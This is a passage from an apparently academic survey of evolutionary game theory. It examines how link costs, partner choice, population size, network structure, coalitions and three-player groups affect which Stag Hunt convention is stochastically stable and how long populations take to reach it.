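Hare: (2 − κ)x + (3 − κ)(1 − x) = 3 − κ − x

The two are equal at the threshold x = (3 − κ)/(5 − κ). If κ is between 2 and 3, Hare players also link only to other Hare players, and the threshold becomes (3 − κ)/(7 − 2κ). The table gives the error counts for 101 people.

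| Cost of a link | Stag share at which payoffs are equal | Errors to leave Hare | Errors to leave Stag | Stable convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 40 | Hare |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 56 | 45 | Hare |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 | both |
| 1.5 | 42.9% | 43 | 58 | Stag |
| 2.5 | 25% | 25 | 75 | Stag |

Hare has the advantage of earning something from every partner, but the cost of links reduces this advantage. A Stag player earns nothing from Hare players but can avoid the cost of linking to them. In general, the outcome changes when the cost of a link reaches the sum of Hare's two payoffs minus what Stag earns against Stag, here 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Goyal and Vega-Redondo report that the outcome also depends on a cost threshold under other rules for forming links and other models of errors.

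When each link costs 2.5, people meet only those who play the same strategy, as if the index of assortativity were 1. Yet leaving Hare still takes 25 errors, because a small group of Stag players offers few partners. In Ely's model one error is enough, because people compare average payoffs, and one Stag partner is then better than any number of Hare partners. If they compared total payoffs, the first person to follow the lone Stag player to another island would give up 98 Hare partners, worth 294 in total, for one Stag partner worth 4. Weidenholzer gives this difference between average and total payoffs as the main reason why free movement leads to Stag while free choice of links leads to Hare.

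### When both people have to agree

Many relationships need the consent of both sides. *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (Jackson and Watts, 2001) models such relationships as links. Both people give up some payoff to have a link, and either can end it. In each period, one pair is picked at random and decides whether to be linked. Then one person is picked at random and may change strategy. Each choice has a small probability of error, and the two kinds of error become rare at the same rate.

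Suppose ten people all play Hare, everyone is linked to everyone else, and each link lowers each side's payoff by 1. If one person switches to Stag by mistake, that person loses 1 on every link and starts cutting them. Once alone, they expect to meet Hare players, so they go back to Hare. But if two people switch, they can keep the link between them and cut the rest. Each then has only one partner, who plays Stag, so neither wants to switch back.

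Once a Hare population has two Stag players, their group can grow by one error at a time. A third person who switches by mistake loses their Hare partners and joins the two Stag players. The same steps work in the other direction, starting with two Hare players in a Stag population. Leaving either convention takes two errors, but leaving any divided state takes only one, so only the two conventions are stable.

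This holds for the payoffs of Stag and Hare whenever a link costs less than 3. If it costs between 3 and 4, only links between Stag players are worth having, and only Stag is stable. Hare can be the only stable convention if even mismatched partners gain from a link. For example, if every payoff were 1 higher and a link cost 0.5, nobody would cut any links, and the model would work like uniform matching.

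A convention can be stable without being payoff-dominant or risk-dominant. Suppose two people who both choose A earn 3 each, two who both choose B earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. If the ten people were permanently linked, only A would be stable, and leaving it would take seven errors. If they can choose their links at a cost of 0.5, everyone playing B is stable too, because leaving either convention takes only two errors. For example, two people who choose B by mistake when everyone else plays A can cut their links to the A players and form a separate group.

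Jackson and Watts get a different result from Goyal and Vega-Redondo mainly because people in their model choose links and strategies separately. Suppose eight of the ten people play Stag and the other two play Hare with each other. A Hare player can consider changing their strategy or their partner, but not both at once. If they switched to Stag, they would earn nothing from their Hare partner. If they kept playing Hare, a link to a Stag player would benefit them, but the Stag player would refuse a link that has a cost and earns nothing. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, the same person could switch to Stag and link to all eight Stag players at once, so divided states don't last, and the number of errors needed depends on the payoffs again.

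The result also depends on how fast links change. Jackson and Watts note that if links change much more slowly than strategies, people who switch strategy by mistake may switch back before the network adjusts. They also describe a model by Droste, Gilles and Johnson in which links need consent and longer links reduce payoffs more. People then form local neighbourhoods, and only the risk-dominant convention is stable.

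### A limited number of partners

Few people can keep up relationships with a whole population. In *Constrained interactions and social coordination*, Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2014) again let people choose strategies and links together, but limited how many links each person can have. They found that a low limit leads to the payoff-dominant convention.

Suppose each person can have at most k partners and everyone plays Hare. If k people switch to Stag by mistake, everyone else will link to them and play Stag too, because that gives the best possible payoff from every link. Leaving Hare therefore takes at most k mistakes, however large the population. In a population of N, leaving Stag takes at least N − k mistakes, because everyone can fill all their links with Stag players as long as k + 1 of them remain. Stag is therefore the only stable convention if k is less than (N − 1)/2.

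When links are free and the payoffs are those of Stag and Hare, even fewer errors are enough to move the population away from Hare. If the limit is ten, eight Stag partners give a payoff of 32, while ten Hare partners give 30. The table makes the same comparison for other limits, again for 101 people.

| Most partners allowed | Errors to leave Hare | Errors to leave Stag | Stable convention |
|---|---|---|---|
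| 10 | 8 | 93 | Stag |
| 50 | 38 | 63 | Stag |
| 80 | 52 | 48 | Hare |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | Hare |

When links are free, the outcome changes at a limit of 75. Below this limit, people can be selective enough for a minority of Stag players to attract everyone. Above it, they have so many links to fill that they must link with most of the population, whatever those people play. Costly links make Hare less likely, so Hare is stable only if the limit is high and links are cheap.

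The limit works this way because people can change their strategy and their partners at the same time. Jackson and Watts also studied a limit on links and found that it affected the shape of the network but made little difference to which strategies people play.

### When people also care who their partners are

Bilancini and Boncinelli added two types of people to Staudigl and Weidenholzer's model. A link to someone of the other type carries a penalty, such as the extra effort of speaking another language. People can see what everyone plays, but they learn a person's type only after linking to them.

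If the penalty is smaller than the difference between the two conventions' payoffs, which is 1 in Stag and Hare, everyone plays Stag in the long run and links only to their own type. If the penalty is large enough, one type plays Stag and the other plays Hare. With 50 people of each type, a penalty of about 8 is enough.

To see why, suppose everyone plays Stag and one person drops all their partners by mistake. About half of the possible new partners are of the other type, and linking to one of them carries a penalty of 8, so the average penalty per new link is slightly more than 4. A link between Stag players earns only 4, so the person doesn't look for new partners, and one error has changed the state permanently. But if each type plays its own strategy, a person's strategy reveals their type, so someone who makes a mistake can find suitable partners again without risk. These divided states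 are the only ones that take more than one error to leave.

Either type can be the one that plays Stag. Unlike in Anwar's model, nothing prevents people from joining the Stag players, yet the conventions still coexist. But the result requires that after an error, people sometimes can't find their former partners to go back to them. Bilancini and Boncinelli suggest that this is common on the internet.

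### When people can't avoid each other

Choosing whom to look for differs from choosing whom to meet. *Evolution and Endogenous Interactions* (Mailath, Samuelson and Shaked, 1994) studies very large populations in which each person has a strategy and an activity that affects whom they meet. Combinations of strategy and activity that earn more become more common. The paper tests whether the population returns to its previous state after a small disturbance, rather than using stochastic stability.

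They first considered fixed activities. In equilibrium, the strategies that meet each other form a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play that a referee could produce by privately giving each player a recommendation they want to follow. For example, if half of all meetings take place in a Stag village and half in a Hare village, the overall pattern is the same as if each pair tossed a coin to decide whether both play Stag or both play Hare.

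A difference between groups can persist even when people can change activities. Suppose one group plays Stag, another plays Hare, and everyone looks for members of their own group. Each person meets someone they were looking for in half of their matches, and someone who was looking for their group in the other half. A member of the Hare group who switches to Stag and looks for Stag players earns 4 in half of their matches. In the other half, they are found by Hare players from their own group and earn nothing. Their average is 2, less than the 3 they earn by staying with Hare.

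With these payoffs, the switch would be worthwhile only if people could choose their partners in more than three quarters of their matches. Mailath and colleagues suggest this could explain why a group stays poor even though its members are no different from anyone else. Helping a few members wouldn't be enough if most of their contacts stayed the same.

The outcome changes if people can go somewhere that others don't. Suppose everyone can go to the same three or more places, and crowding doesn't affect the chance of finding a partner. Mailath and colleagues proved that if one equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff than any other, people play it in every stable set of states, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a set exists. When all places give the same payoff, people drift between them until one is empty. A small group can then go there, play Stag and attract everyone else,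 as on Ely's islands.

### Choosing partners by what they want

Wang and Wu (2023), in *Partner Choice and Morality*, conclude from models in which people move or form links that people generally reach efficient outcomes if they are free enough to choose both partners and strategies. Jackson and Watts's model is an exception, and so is Goyal and Vega-Redondo's when link costs are low. In their own model, Wang and Wu assume that finding a new partner costs nothing and ask which preferences survive.

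In their model, everyone has one partner. A matching is stable if each pair plays a Nash equilibrium given what the two people want, and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners and play some equilibrium with each other. The second condition rules out the Hare convention even if everyone is selfish, because two Hare players could agree to pair up and play Stag, earning 4 each instead of 3. Since pairs can coordinate their choices, this switch doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

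Preferences then spread according to the payoffs people earn. A preference is evolutionarily stable against another if, whatever share of the population has each, people with the first earn at least as much as people with the second in every stable matching, and more in at least one. This test compares earnings, whereas stochastic stability depends on the number of errors needed to move between conventions.

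Suppose people can see each other's preferences, and some want to maximise the pair's total payoff and also slightly prefer partners like themselves. These people pair up with each other and play the efficient strategies, so nobody else can exploit them. This makes their preferences stable against those of any group whose members may play inefficiently with each other. Alger and Weibull took the tendency to meet one's own kind as given, but here it results from how people choose partners.

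If preferences are hidden, slightly favouring one's own kind may not be enough to keep efficient behaviour secure, because people can't always tell whom they would be leaving their partner for. Wang and Wu found that efficient behaviour is still secure if people care about the pair's total payoff when their partner has the same preference, and get nothing from any other match.

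## Do the results hold for large populations and realistic times?

Stochastic stability describes a population of fixed size whose errors become increasingly rare. Real populations are large, and their errors are not that rare. If each of a million people errs once in a hundred choices, about 10,000 err in every period, and the population is almost never in a state where everyone plays the same strategy. Even a small population may take longer to reach the stable convention than any society lasts.

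### When the population grows and errors stay as common

Stag is stable if people imitate after a single random match, as in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model. Miękisz found that when the error probability is small but fixed and the population grows, the outcome in that model depends on how many people revise at once.

Suppose one person revises at a time and, with the error probability, chooses the strategy that earned less. The table uses the payoffs of the running example to compare the time the population spends with everyone playing Stag and with everyone playing Hare.

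| Error probability | 12 people | 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Hare, 23 times as long | Hare, 16,000 times as long |
| 1 in 1,000 | Stag, 2.1 times as long | Hare, 2.4 times as long |
| 1 in 10,000 | Stag, 190 times as long | Stag, 170,000 times as long |

At both population sizes, Stag is the more common convention once errors are rare enough. But at an error probability of one in 1,000, doubling the population makes Hare more common.

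To move from Hare to Stag, the population has to pass through every number of Stag players in between. While they are few, Stag players earn more than Hare players only if they happen to meet each other. With six Stag players among 24 people, this happens in about one period in 600. If errors are more common than that, the next step up is more likely to come from an error than from a lucky matching. In a very large population, nearly every step up to 60 per cent Stag players has to come from an error, which gives Hare the same advantage as in the averaging model.

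Miękisz proved that if the error probability is low enough and stays fixed, a sufficiently large population has only a small share of Stag players nearly all the time. The theorem also covers people who revise independently, as long as two people very rarely revise in the same period.

If everyone revises at once, Stag keeps its advantage in large populations. Suppose 1,000 people all play Hare and each errs with probability 1 per cent. In about one period in 450,000, exactly two of them err and meet each other, and everyone else then copies them. Leaving Stag requires more than a third of the population to err in the same period, which has a probability below 10⁻³⁹⁰. If only one person could respond to the two who met, a single such period would not be enough to move the population to Stag.

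The most common convention can change twice as a population grows. In the earlier example where a Hare player earns 3.9 against a Stag player, Hare is stable in populations of up to 40 people and Stag in those of 82 or more. If the error probability is low but fixed, and people rarely revise at the same time, Hare becomes the most common convention again in very large populations. Miękisz's survey derives this sequence for coordination games in general, and shows that the population size at which Hare returns grows without limit as errors become rarer.

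### Why many people act like many rounds

Miękisz points out that adding people has the same effect as adding rounds of matching between revisions. Both make the average payoffs more predictable. Suppose half the population plays Stag, so that Hare earns more in a typical matching. Stag earns more in about 2 per cent of matchings with 12 people, but in fewer than one in ten trillion with 1,000 people.

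Clustering is harmless as long as every matching remains possible, but only if errors are much rarer than even the luckiest matchings that help Stag. In a large population, those matchings are so improbable that no realistic error rate is low enough.

Typical payoffs then determine the outcome, and they depend on how often people meet others who play the same strategy. Suppose people revise their strategies one at a time and are matched according to their current strategies, with an index of assortativity r. At a low but fixed error rate, a large population mostly plays Hare if r is below 1/3 and Stag if r is above 1/3, even though every matching is possible in both cases. Geographic clustering changes the typical payoffs only if people who play the same strategy tend to live near each other.

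### A stable convention that people rarely play

The order of the two limits can also matter on a network. Miękisz's *Statistical Mechanics of Spatial Evolutionary Games* defines a kind of stability that suits large populations, because it counts a convention together with the states close to it. A convention is ensemble stable at a given level of noise if each person departs from it with a small probability, however large the population is. It is low-noise ensemble stable if lowering the noise makes this probability as small as one likes.

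An example in Miękisz's *Long-run behavior of games with many players* shows how the two kinds of stability can differ. People live on a large grid with opposite edges joined, play with their four neighbours and make logit errors. The payoffs below use a particular value for how much higher B's payoff is than C's.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
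| **B** | 0.1 | 2.00005 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Strategy A always earns less than C, so it is never a best reply. The two people in a pair always earn the same, so the sum of one payoff per link is a potential function. With N people there are 2N links, and the potential is 0.0001N higher when everyone plays B than when everyone plays C. B is therefore the only stochastically stable convention.

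But people have more ways to depart from C than from B. Someone who leaves the C convention loses 4 by choosing either A or B. Someone who leaves the B convention loses about 4 by choosing C but 7.6 by choosing A. At a noise level η of 0.5, an error that loses 4 has a probability of about one in 3,000, and one that loses 7.6 has a probability of about one in four million. Each person therefore has two relatively likely errors in the C convention but only one in the B convention, so more states lie close to C.

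Each of these states is less likely than the convention itself, but in a large population there are so many that their total probability matters more. With each additional person, the total weight of the states near C grows by a factor of about 1.00067, and that of the states near B by about 1.00054. Because this small difference compounds, a population of 10,000 spends about four times as long near C as near B, and a population of 100,000 spends several hundred thousand times as long.

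If the noise level falls to 0.4, errors become so rare that the extra kind of error no longer makes up for B's higher payoff, and a large population mostly plays B. Miękisz proved that this pattern occurs whenever B's advantage is small enough, but it has to be very small. If B players earned 2.0001 with each other, B would also prevail at a noise level of 0.5. Without A, each convention would have only one likely error, and B would prevail at any noise level. So adding a strategy that nobody should play can change what a large population does, even when it doesn't change which convention is stochastically stable.

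With Stag and Hare on the same grid, Hare prevails in both limits because it adds 1 more to the potential per link than Stag does. *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games* shows that the limits can give different results with only two strategies when people play in threes.

### How long does a population wait?

A long-run prediction is of little use if play takes too long to reach it. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, credit Ellison with first stressing this point. Ellison compared uniform matching with the ring.

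Suppose 101 people all play Stag, each errs with probability 1 per cent per period, and matching is uniform. The population can leave Stag once 40 people err in the same period, which happens about once every 10⁵² periods. Even at one period per second, that is far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds. With 201 people, the wait is about 10¹⁰³ periods.

On a ring with two neighbours on each side, two adjacent errors can start a contagion. Among 101 people, such a pair of errors occurs about once in 100 periods. A longer ring has more places where a contagion can start, so the wait for one does not grow exponentially with the population. The wait grows with the number of neighbours, because more people then have to err together. Ellison concluded that history determines the outcome when everyone interacts with everyone, while evolutionary forces may determine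 it when people interact with small groups.

### Which networks are slow?

Montanari and Saberi studied how long a population with logit errors takes to reach the risk-dominant convention when noise is very low. They found that the number of neighbours is not the most important factor.

When people switch from Stag to Hare one at a time, the first ones lose payoff, but after enough have switched, the next ones gain. The largest net loss along the way can depend on the order in which people switch. Let D be the smallest value it can take across all orders. The wait to leave Stag is roughly exp(D/η), where η is again the level of noise.

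With payoffs averaged over each person's partners, D is 41 for 101 people under uniform matching. On a ring with two neighbours on each side, the first person to switch loses 2, the second, next to them, loses 0.75, and the third gains, so D is 2.75 whatever the size of the ring. At a noise level of η = 0.5, exp(D/η) is about 4 × 10³⁵ for uniform matching and 245 for the ring.

Change is also fast on a grid where everyone has four neighbours. The net loss need never exceed 4, which it reaches when a compact block of Hare players has seven members. As a block grows, the number of links inside it rises faster than the number of links to Stag players outside, so a large enough block tends to keep growing. Physicists call this nucleation, which is also how crystals start to form. The size a block must reach to keep growing depends on the payoffs, not on the size of the grid.

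On a random network where everyone has four neighbours, by contrast, the wait grows exponentially with the population. Each person has as many links as on the grid, but even a large group in a random network has many links to people outside it, so Hare players at its edge continue to face many Stag players. For the payoffs of Stag and Hare, Montanari and Saberi's result applies to random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, as long as that number is at least three.

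They also studied small-world networks, in which people on a grid have some extra links to people farther away. If distant links are common enough, the network behaves like a random one and the wait can grow exponentially. If most of the extra links are short, Hare spreads as on a grid, but small, tightly connected groups may resist at the end. The size of these groups grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the population, and so does the lower bound on D.

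These precise waiting times are for logit errors. Montanari and Saberi showed that, under a wider class of error rules that includes Ellison's uniform errors, waiting times remain short on grids and long on networks where every small group has enough neighbours outside it.

### When errors are common

Waiting times can be much shorter when noise is moderate. Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, call diffusion fast if the expected wait until an innovation spreads widely stays below a limit that does not depend on the size of the network. They proved that diffusion is fast on any network if the innovation's payoff advantage is large enough and people's responses are noisy enough. With logit errors, the average wait is less than 80 revision periods if the error rate is at least 5 per cent and the innovation's payoff is at least 150 per cent higher than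 that of the status quo.

Under uniform matching, one can see why a higher error rate makes such a difference. Suppose a share y of a large population plays Hare. With logit errors, a person who revises chooses Hare with probability:

1 / (1 + exp((2 − 5y)/η))

At a noise level of 0.5, people in the Stag convention err 1.8 per cent of the time. Starting from Stag, the share of Hare players settles just above 2 per cent. If it rises further, people choose Hare at a rate below the current share, so the share tends to fall back. Only a very unlikely run of errors can take it past about 33 per cent, where people start to choose Hare at a rate above the current share and it tends to keep growing.

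At a noise level of 0.75, people in the Stag convention err 6.5 per cent of the time. Until Hare's share of the population reaches about 98 per cent, people who revise choose Hare with a probability higher than that share, so Hare spreads steadily without any rare event. For these payoffs, the wait to leave the Stag convention stops growing exponentially with the population once the error rate reaches about 6 per cent.

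*The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) extends Kreindler and Young's bound to networks where people can have different numbers of neighbours and influence can run in only one direction along a link. Such bounds are useful because researchers rarely know the exact shape of a social network, and people keep forming and breaking links.

*Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* finds a similar effect of noise when people learn from their own past payoffs. If they choose inaccurately or forget quickly, they all come to favour Hare, whatever they favoured at first, but if they choose accurately or have long memories, their first inclinations can determine where the population ends up.

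Without errors, a large population may never agree on one convention. McAlister, Fefferman and Mengesha (2025), in *Nonlinear Nonlocal Diffusion Equations for the Analysis of Coordination*, model a continuum of people spread over space who adjust their strategies towards their best replies. The population can settle permanently into neighbouring bands with different strategies, much as different regions have different dialects. All conventions in the model have equal payoffs, so it predicts whether people come to agree, but not which convention they choose.

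### When small groups decide together

The models so far assume that people revise on their own. Friends or colleagues may also agree to change together. Newton and Angus (2013), in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, found that this can also slow the spread of a better convention, although it seems likely to help.

In their model, two people who use the old convention earn 1 each, two who use the new one earn v each, where v > 1, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. The new convention is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Connected groups up to a certain size can change strategies together if no member loses by it, and each member errs with the same small probability.

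On a grid where everyone has four neighbours and revises alone, the new convention needs two errors to get started if v is below 3. As in Ellison's analysis of the grid, these create a block of four, which single errors can then extend. Allowing groups of up to four to decide together has different effects depending on v:

- If v is below 1.5, the new convention needs three errors. Each person in the block of four has two neighbours who use the new convention and earns 2v. Two adjacent members can return to the old convention together and earn 3 each, which is more. Only a block of nine is safe, because its central member has no reason to leave.
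- If v is between 1.5 and 2, two errors are still necessary, but the block can then grow without any more. Two people beside it can adopt the new convention together and earn 2v each instead of 3.
- If v is at least 2, no errors are necessary. Four people in a square can switch together and earn at least as much as before.

With an error probability of 1 per cent, needing three errors instead of two lengthens the wait from on the order of 10,000 periods to on the order of a million. In simulations with that error probability, people who revised alone took about as long to adopt the new convention with v = 1.1 as with v = 2. When groups of up to eight could decide together, adoption took over 200 times as long with v = 1.1 as with v = 2.

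Newton and Angus also simulated five real networks. At low values of v, group decisions slowed adoption in a karate club, a Zambian tailor shop and part of Facebook, but not among coauthors in network science or households exchanging taro in a Papuan village. At high values of v, they sped up adoption in all five. On rings and under uniform matching, group decisions never lengthen the wait for adoption by an order of magnitude, because there are no lasting mixed states for groups to undo.

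Group decisions can also change which outcome is stable when the payoff-dominant and risk-dominant conventions differ. Newton and Angus found that medium-sized groups of closely connected people may settle on the payoff-dominant convention while large ones settle on the risk-dominant one.

For example, suppose a village of 11 people and a village of 101 play Stag and Hare. Single friendships connect the villages, and up to nine people can switch together. In the small village, nine Hare players who switch to Stag earn 32 each instead of 30, and the others then follow, so leaving Hare takes no errors. In the large village, leaving Hare still takes 54 errors and leaving Stag takes 39. In the long run, the small village plays Stag and the large one plays Hare.

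### Why the findings seem to conflict

Play on the same network can converge slowly in one study and quickly in another because the studies make different assumptions about players' errors and use different end points to measure convergence time.

| Study | Errors | Size of errors | Wait ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Saberi | mainly logit | close to zero | everyone has switched |
| Kreindler and Young | logit and similar rules | moderate | the innovation is widespread |
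| Newton and Angus, theory | uniform | close to zero | everyone has switched |
| Newton and Angus, simulations | uniform | 1 or 10 per cent | at least 95 or 80 per cent have switched |

In a large random network, Hare spreads slowly when errors are very rare, because many people have to switch at a loss before it can take hold. It can spread quickly when errors are common, because enough people are already trying it. The choice of end point affects the measured adoption time most on small-world networks, where a few tightly connected groups can delay full adoption long after most people have switched.

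Waits that count as "fast" can also differ greatly in length. Newton and Angus note that by Montanari and Saberi's standard, all the cases on their grid are fast, because the number of errors needed does not grow with the population. But at an error probability of 1 per cent, one additional error makes the wait about a hundred times as long.

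## What happens when three or more people play together?

In most models so far, people meet in pairs or add up the payoffs from separate games with each neighbour. But some projects need more than two people. If a stag hunt takes three, a hunter who waits for the stag depends on both others, and anyone who leaves spoils the hunt for two people.

### A hunt for three

In an example by Kamiński and colleagues, three hunters can catch a stag worth 6 only if they all take part, and they share it equally. A hunter acting alone can catch a hare worth 1. Each cell gives one player's payoff.

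| | Both others play Stag | One other plays Stag | Neither plays Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three numbers describe what matters for best replies in such a game:

- a is how much more Stag earns than Hare when both others play Stag.
- b is how much more Hare earns than Stag when one of the others plays Stag.
- c is how much more Hare earns than Stag when neither of them does.

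In this hunt, all three are 1. If a and c are both positive, both conventions are strict equilibria. If a is positive and c is negative, only the first strategy's convention is an equilibrium. If both are negative, neither is, and the only evolutionarily stable state is a mixture.

As in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, people meet at random, and those who revise their strategy copy the one that earned more on average in that period. Here, they meet in groups of three.

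### Three errors against a fifth of the population

When everyone else plays Hare, one or two Stag players catch nothing. If three Stag players are in the same group, they earn 2 each while everyone else earns 1, and the others can then copy them. It therefore takes three errors to move the population away from Hare, however large it is.

This is true even if people revise one at a time. A successful group of three hunters still brings the Stag average to 1.5 when there are four Stag players and to 1.2 when there are five. With six, a second full group can form. In the two-player game, by contrast, revising one at a time required an extra error.

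In a Stag population, Hare players lower the average Stag payoff most when each joins a different group, because each then leaves two Stag players with nothing. Hare earns more on average once over half of the Stag players get nothing. This requires more than a fifth of the population to play Hare by mistake.

| People | Errors to leave Hare | Errors to leave Stag | Stable convention |
|---|---|---|---|
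| 6 | 3 | 2 | Hare |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | Hare |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | both |
| 15 | 3 | 4 | Stag |
| 30 | 3 | 7 | Stag |

Kamiński and colleagues proved that a large enough population selects Stag if players earn more under the Stag convention than a Hare player can earn in a group with at least one other Hare player. As with pairs, the required population size can be arbitrarily large. If two Hare players grouped with one Stag player earned 1.9 each instead of 1, Hare would be stable in populations of up to 21 people and Stag in populations of 24 or more.

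In a two-player coordination game, a Hare player who meets a Stag player always earns less than a Stag player earns against another Stag player, since otherwise Stag would not be an equilibrium. With three players, two Hare players may do very well at the expense of one Stag player, even if a single Hare player does badly against two Stag players.

For example, suppose two Hare players who share a group with a Stag player earned 3 each. Two errors would then be enough to leave Stag in any population of six or more, while leaving Hare would still take three. Hare would be stable even in very large populations, although the Stag convention gives everyone a higher payoff. If, in addition, two Stag players who share a group with a Hare player earned 1.5 each, two errors would also be enough to leave Hare, and both conventions would be stable in every population of six or more.

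### What clustering can still change

The argument about supports also applies to groups of three. There are 1,401,400 ways to divide 15 people into groups of three. As long as all of them are possible, Stag is the only stable convention.

In groups of three, Stag may not be the stable convention even if any two Stag players can meet. If the matching rule always forms as few all-Stag groups as possible, two Stag players can still share a group, but three do so only when there are too few Hare players to separate them. Under this rule, it takes 13 errors instead of three for the population to leave Hare, and Hare becomes the stable convention.

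When both conventions are stable, the long-run shares again depend on the matching probabilities. Suppose 12 people play the hunt and everyone revises in every period. After three errors in a Hare population, the population switches to Stag only if the three Stag players land in the same group, which has probability 1/55 under uniform matching. After three errors in a Stag population, it switches to Hare only if the three Hare players land in different groups, which has probability 27/55. As errors become rare, the population therefore spends 27 times as long at Hare as at Stag.

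As in the two-player game with four people, assortative matching can change this ratio but geographic clustering cannot. If the three Stag players end up together half the time and the three Hare players end up in separate groups only one time in ten, the population spends five sixths of its time at Stag.

### When a convention is not an equilibrium

In the other two classes of games, at least one convention is vulnerable to a single newcomer. The names Stag and Hare no longer fit, so here is an example with strategies A and B:

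| | Both others play A | One other plays A | Neither plays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **B** | 1 | 5 | 3 |

A lone A player among B players earns 4, more than the B players earn on average. One error is therefore enough to move the population away from B, while moving it away from A takes two. Kamiński and colleagues proved that A is the stable convention in every large enough population when a is positive and c is negative. In this example, a population of six is large enough, although everyone would earn more if they all played B.

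This result relies on many people revising at once. When between a third and two thirds of the population plays A, B earns more in every possible matching. If two people almost never revise in the same period, A spreads while it is rare, but its share of the population cannot rise through this range. Kamiński and colleagues showed that if errors are rare and simultaneous revisions are rare enough, the share playing A is at most a third nearly all the time.

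When a and c are both negative, one error is enough to move a large population away from either convention. Both conventions are then stochastically stable, although neither is an equilibrium. Imitators stay at a convention until someone makes an error, because everyone they could copy is playing the same strategy. If everyone copies a single newcomer in one step, the population spends half its time at each convention, whatever the matching rule.

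If people revise at different times, the population passes through mixed states, where the more successful strategy can depend on the matching. Clustering and the pace of revision can then change the long-run shares. Kamiński and colleagues gave conditions under which the population spends almost all its time at B if people rarely revise and errors are rarer still. One condition is that the B convention has a higher payoff than the A convention.

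### The hunt without lucky groups

If people compare payoffs averaged over all possible groups, three Stag players no longer benefit from meeting by chance. In a population of 15, it then takes 12 errors instead of three to leave the state where everyone plays Hare, and still takes four to leave the one where everyone plays Stag. In a large population where a share x plays Stag, a Stag player finds two Stag partners with probability x². Stag earns more than Hare only if 2x² is greater than 1, which means more than about 71 per cent of people must play Stag.

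The threshold is even higher for larger hunts. If each hunter's share is still worth twice as much as a hare, it is 79 per cent for a hunt that needs four people, 84 per cent for five and 93 per cent for ten.

Kim (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection in n-Person Coordination Games*, studied many-player games in a single population with averaged payoffs, and found that symmetric coordination games with two strategies have a unique stable convention, which in the hunt is Hare. Kamiński and colleagues expect the same model to describe random groups when the population grows and the error rate stays fixed. Miękisz proved the corresponding result for pairs.

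Because the Stag payoff is not linear in x, different kinds of errors could in principle select different conventions. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, found a condition that rules this out. A strategy is stochastically dominant if, for every size of payoff advantage, it has an advantage of at least that size in at least as large a range of states as the other strategy does. Sandholm proved that a convention is stable under every noisy best-reply rule in a broad class if and only if its strategy is stochastically dominant. (If the two ranges are sometimes equal, other conventions may be stable too.)

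Hare meets this condition in the hunt. It has an advantage of more than 0.5 whenever fewer than half of the people play Stag, while Stag has such an advantage only when more than 87 per cent do. Sandholm also proved that, for these rules, the result is the same whether errors become rare first or the population becomes large first. The conflict between the two limits in the random-group model therefore comes from imitation and lucky groups.

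A more valuable stag can change the outcome, and how valuable it must be depends on the type of error players make. With uniform errors, Stag must be the better reply when half the population plays it. A Stag player's two partners then both play Stag only a quarter of the time, so a share must be worth more than 4. With logit errors, Stag's advantage must be positive on average over all values of x, so a share worth more than 3 is enough. Under the probit rule, where random disturbances to payoffs follow a normal distribution, errors that lose a lot of payoff are even rarer, and the threshold is about 2.7.

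### The hunt on a triangular grid

In *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games*, Miękisz places people on a triangular grid, where each person has six neighbours and belongs to six small triangles. Each person plays a three-player game in each of their triangles, using the same strategy in all six. One randomly chosen person revises their strategy at a time, with logit errors.

This game has a potential function that adds up one number for each triangle. In the hunt, that number is 2 if all three people play Hare, 1 if one plays Stag, 0 if two do, and 1 if all three do. The potential is therefore highest when everyone plays Hare, so Hare is the only stable convention.

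For any game in which both conventions are equilibria, Stag is stable on this grid if a is greater than b + c, and Hare is stable if a is smaller. The condition is the same under uniform matching with averaged payoffs and logit errors, because the chances of meeting two, one or no Stag players are each one third when averaged over all values of x. Hare is therefore stable in the hunt both on the grid and under this uniform matching. The change from Stag in random groups to Hare on the grid comes from replacing imitation after single matches with best replies to average or total payoffs.

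If each hunter's share is worth exactly 3, then a = b + c and both conventions are stochastically stable, with the population spending half its time in each. But a person who leaves the Stag convention loses 12 over six games, while one who leaves the Hare convention loses only 6. Departing from Hare is therefore easier, and more of the likely states are close to Hare than to Stag.

At a noise level η of 1, a population of 1,000 spends about 12 times as long near Hare as near Stag. A population of 10,000 spends about 50 billion times as long there. Miękisz proved that when a = b + c, large populations with a low but fixed noise level stay close to the Hare convention if b is positive and to the Stag convention if b is negative.

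The grid can also sustain mixtures that imitation eliminates. In the example with A and B, a regular pattern in which every triangle contains one A player and two B players has the highest potential. The A player earns 4 and the B players earn 5 in each game, and nobody wants to switch. Miękisz proved that when a and b are positive and c is negative, this pattern is stochastically stable if b is greater than a, and the A convention is if b is smaller. If a and b are equal, both are stochastically stable, but large populations favour the pattern if a is greater than −c and the A convention if a is smaller than −c.

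### The hunt on a ring

Miękisz also studied a ring where each person earns a payoff only from the game they play with the two people beside them. Someone who switches strategy also affects both neighbours' games, but earns nothing from those games. As a result, the ring has no potential function, and a valuable stag is no longer enough to make Stag stable.

With uniform errors, only b matters. At the border between a block of Stag players and a block of Hare players, each person has one neighbour of each kind. If b is positive, Hare is the better reply there, so one error is enough for Hare to spread around the whole ring. For the ring to leave Hare, at least every second person must make an error. In the stag hunt, one Hare neighbour is enough to make the hunt fail, so Hare is stable however much a stag is worth.

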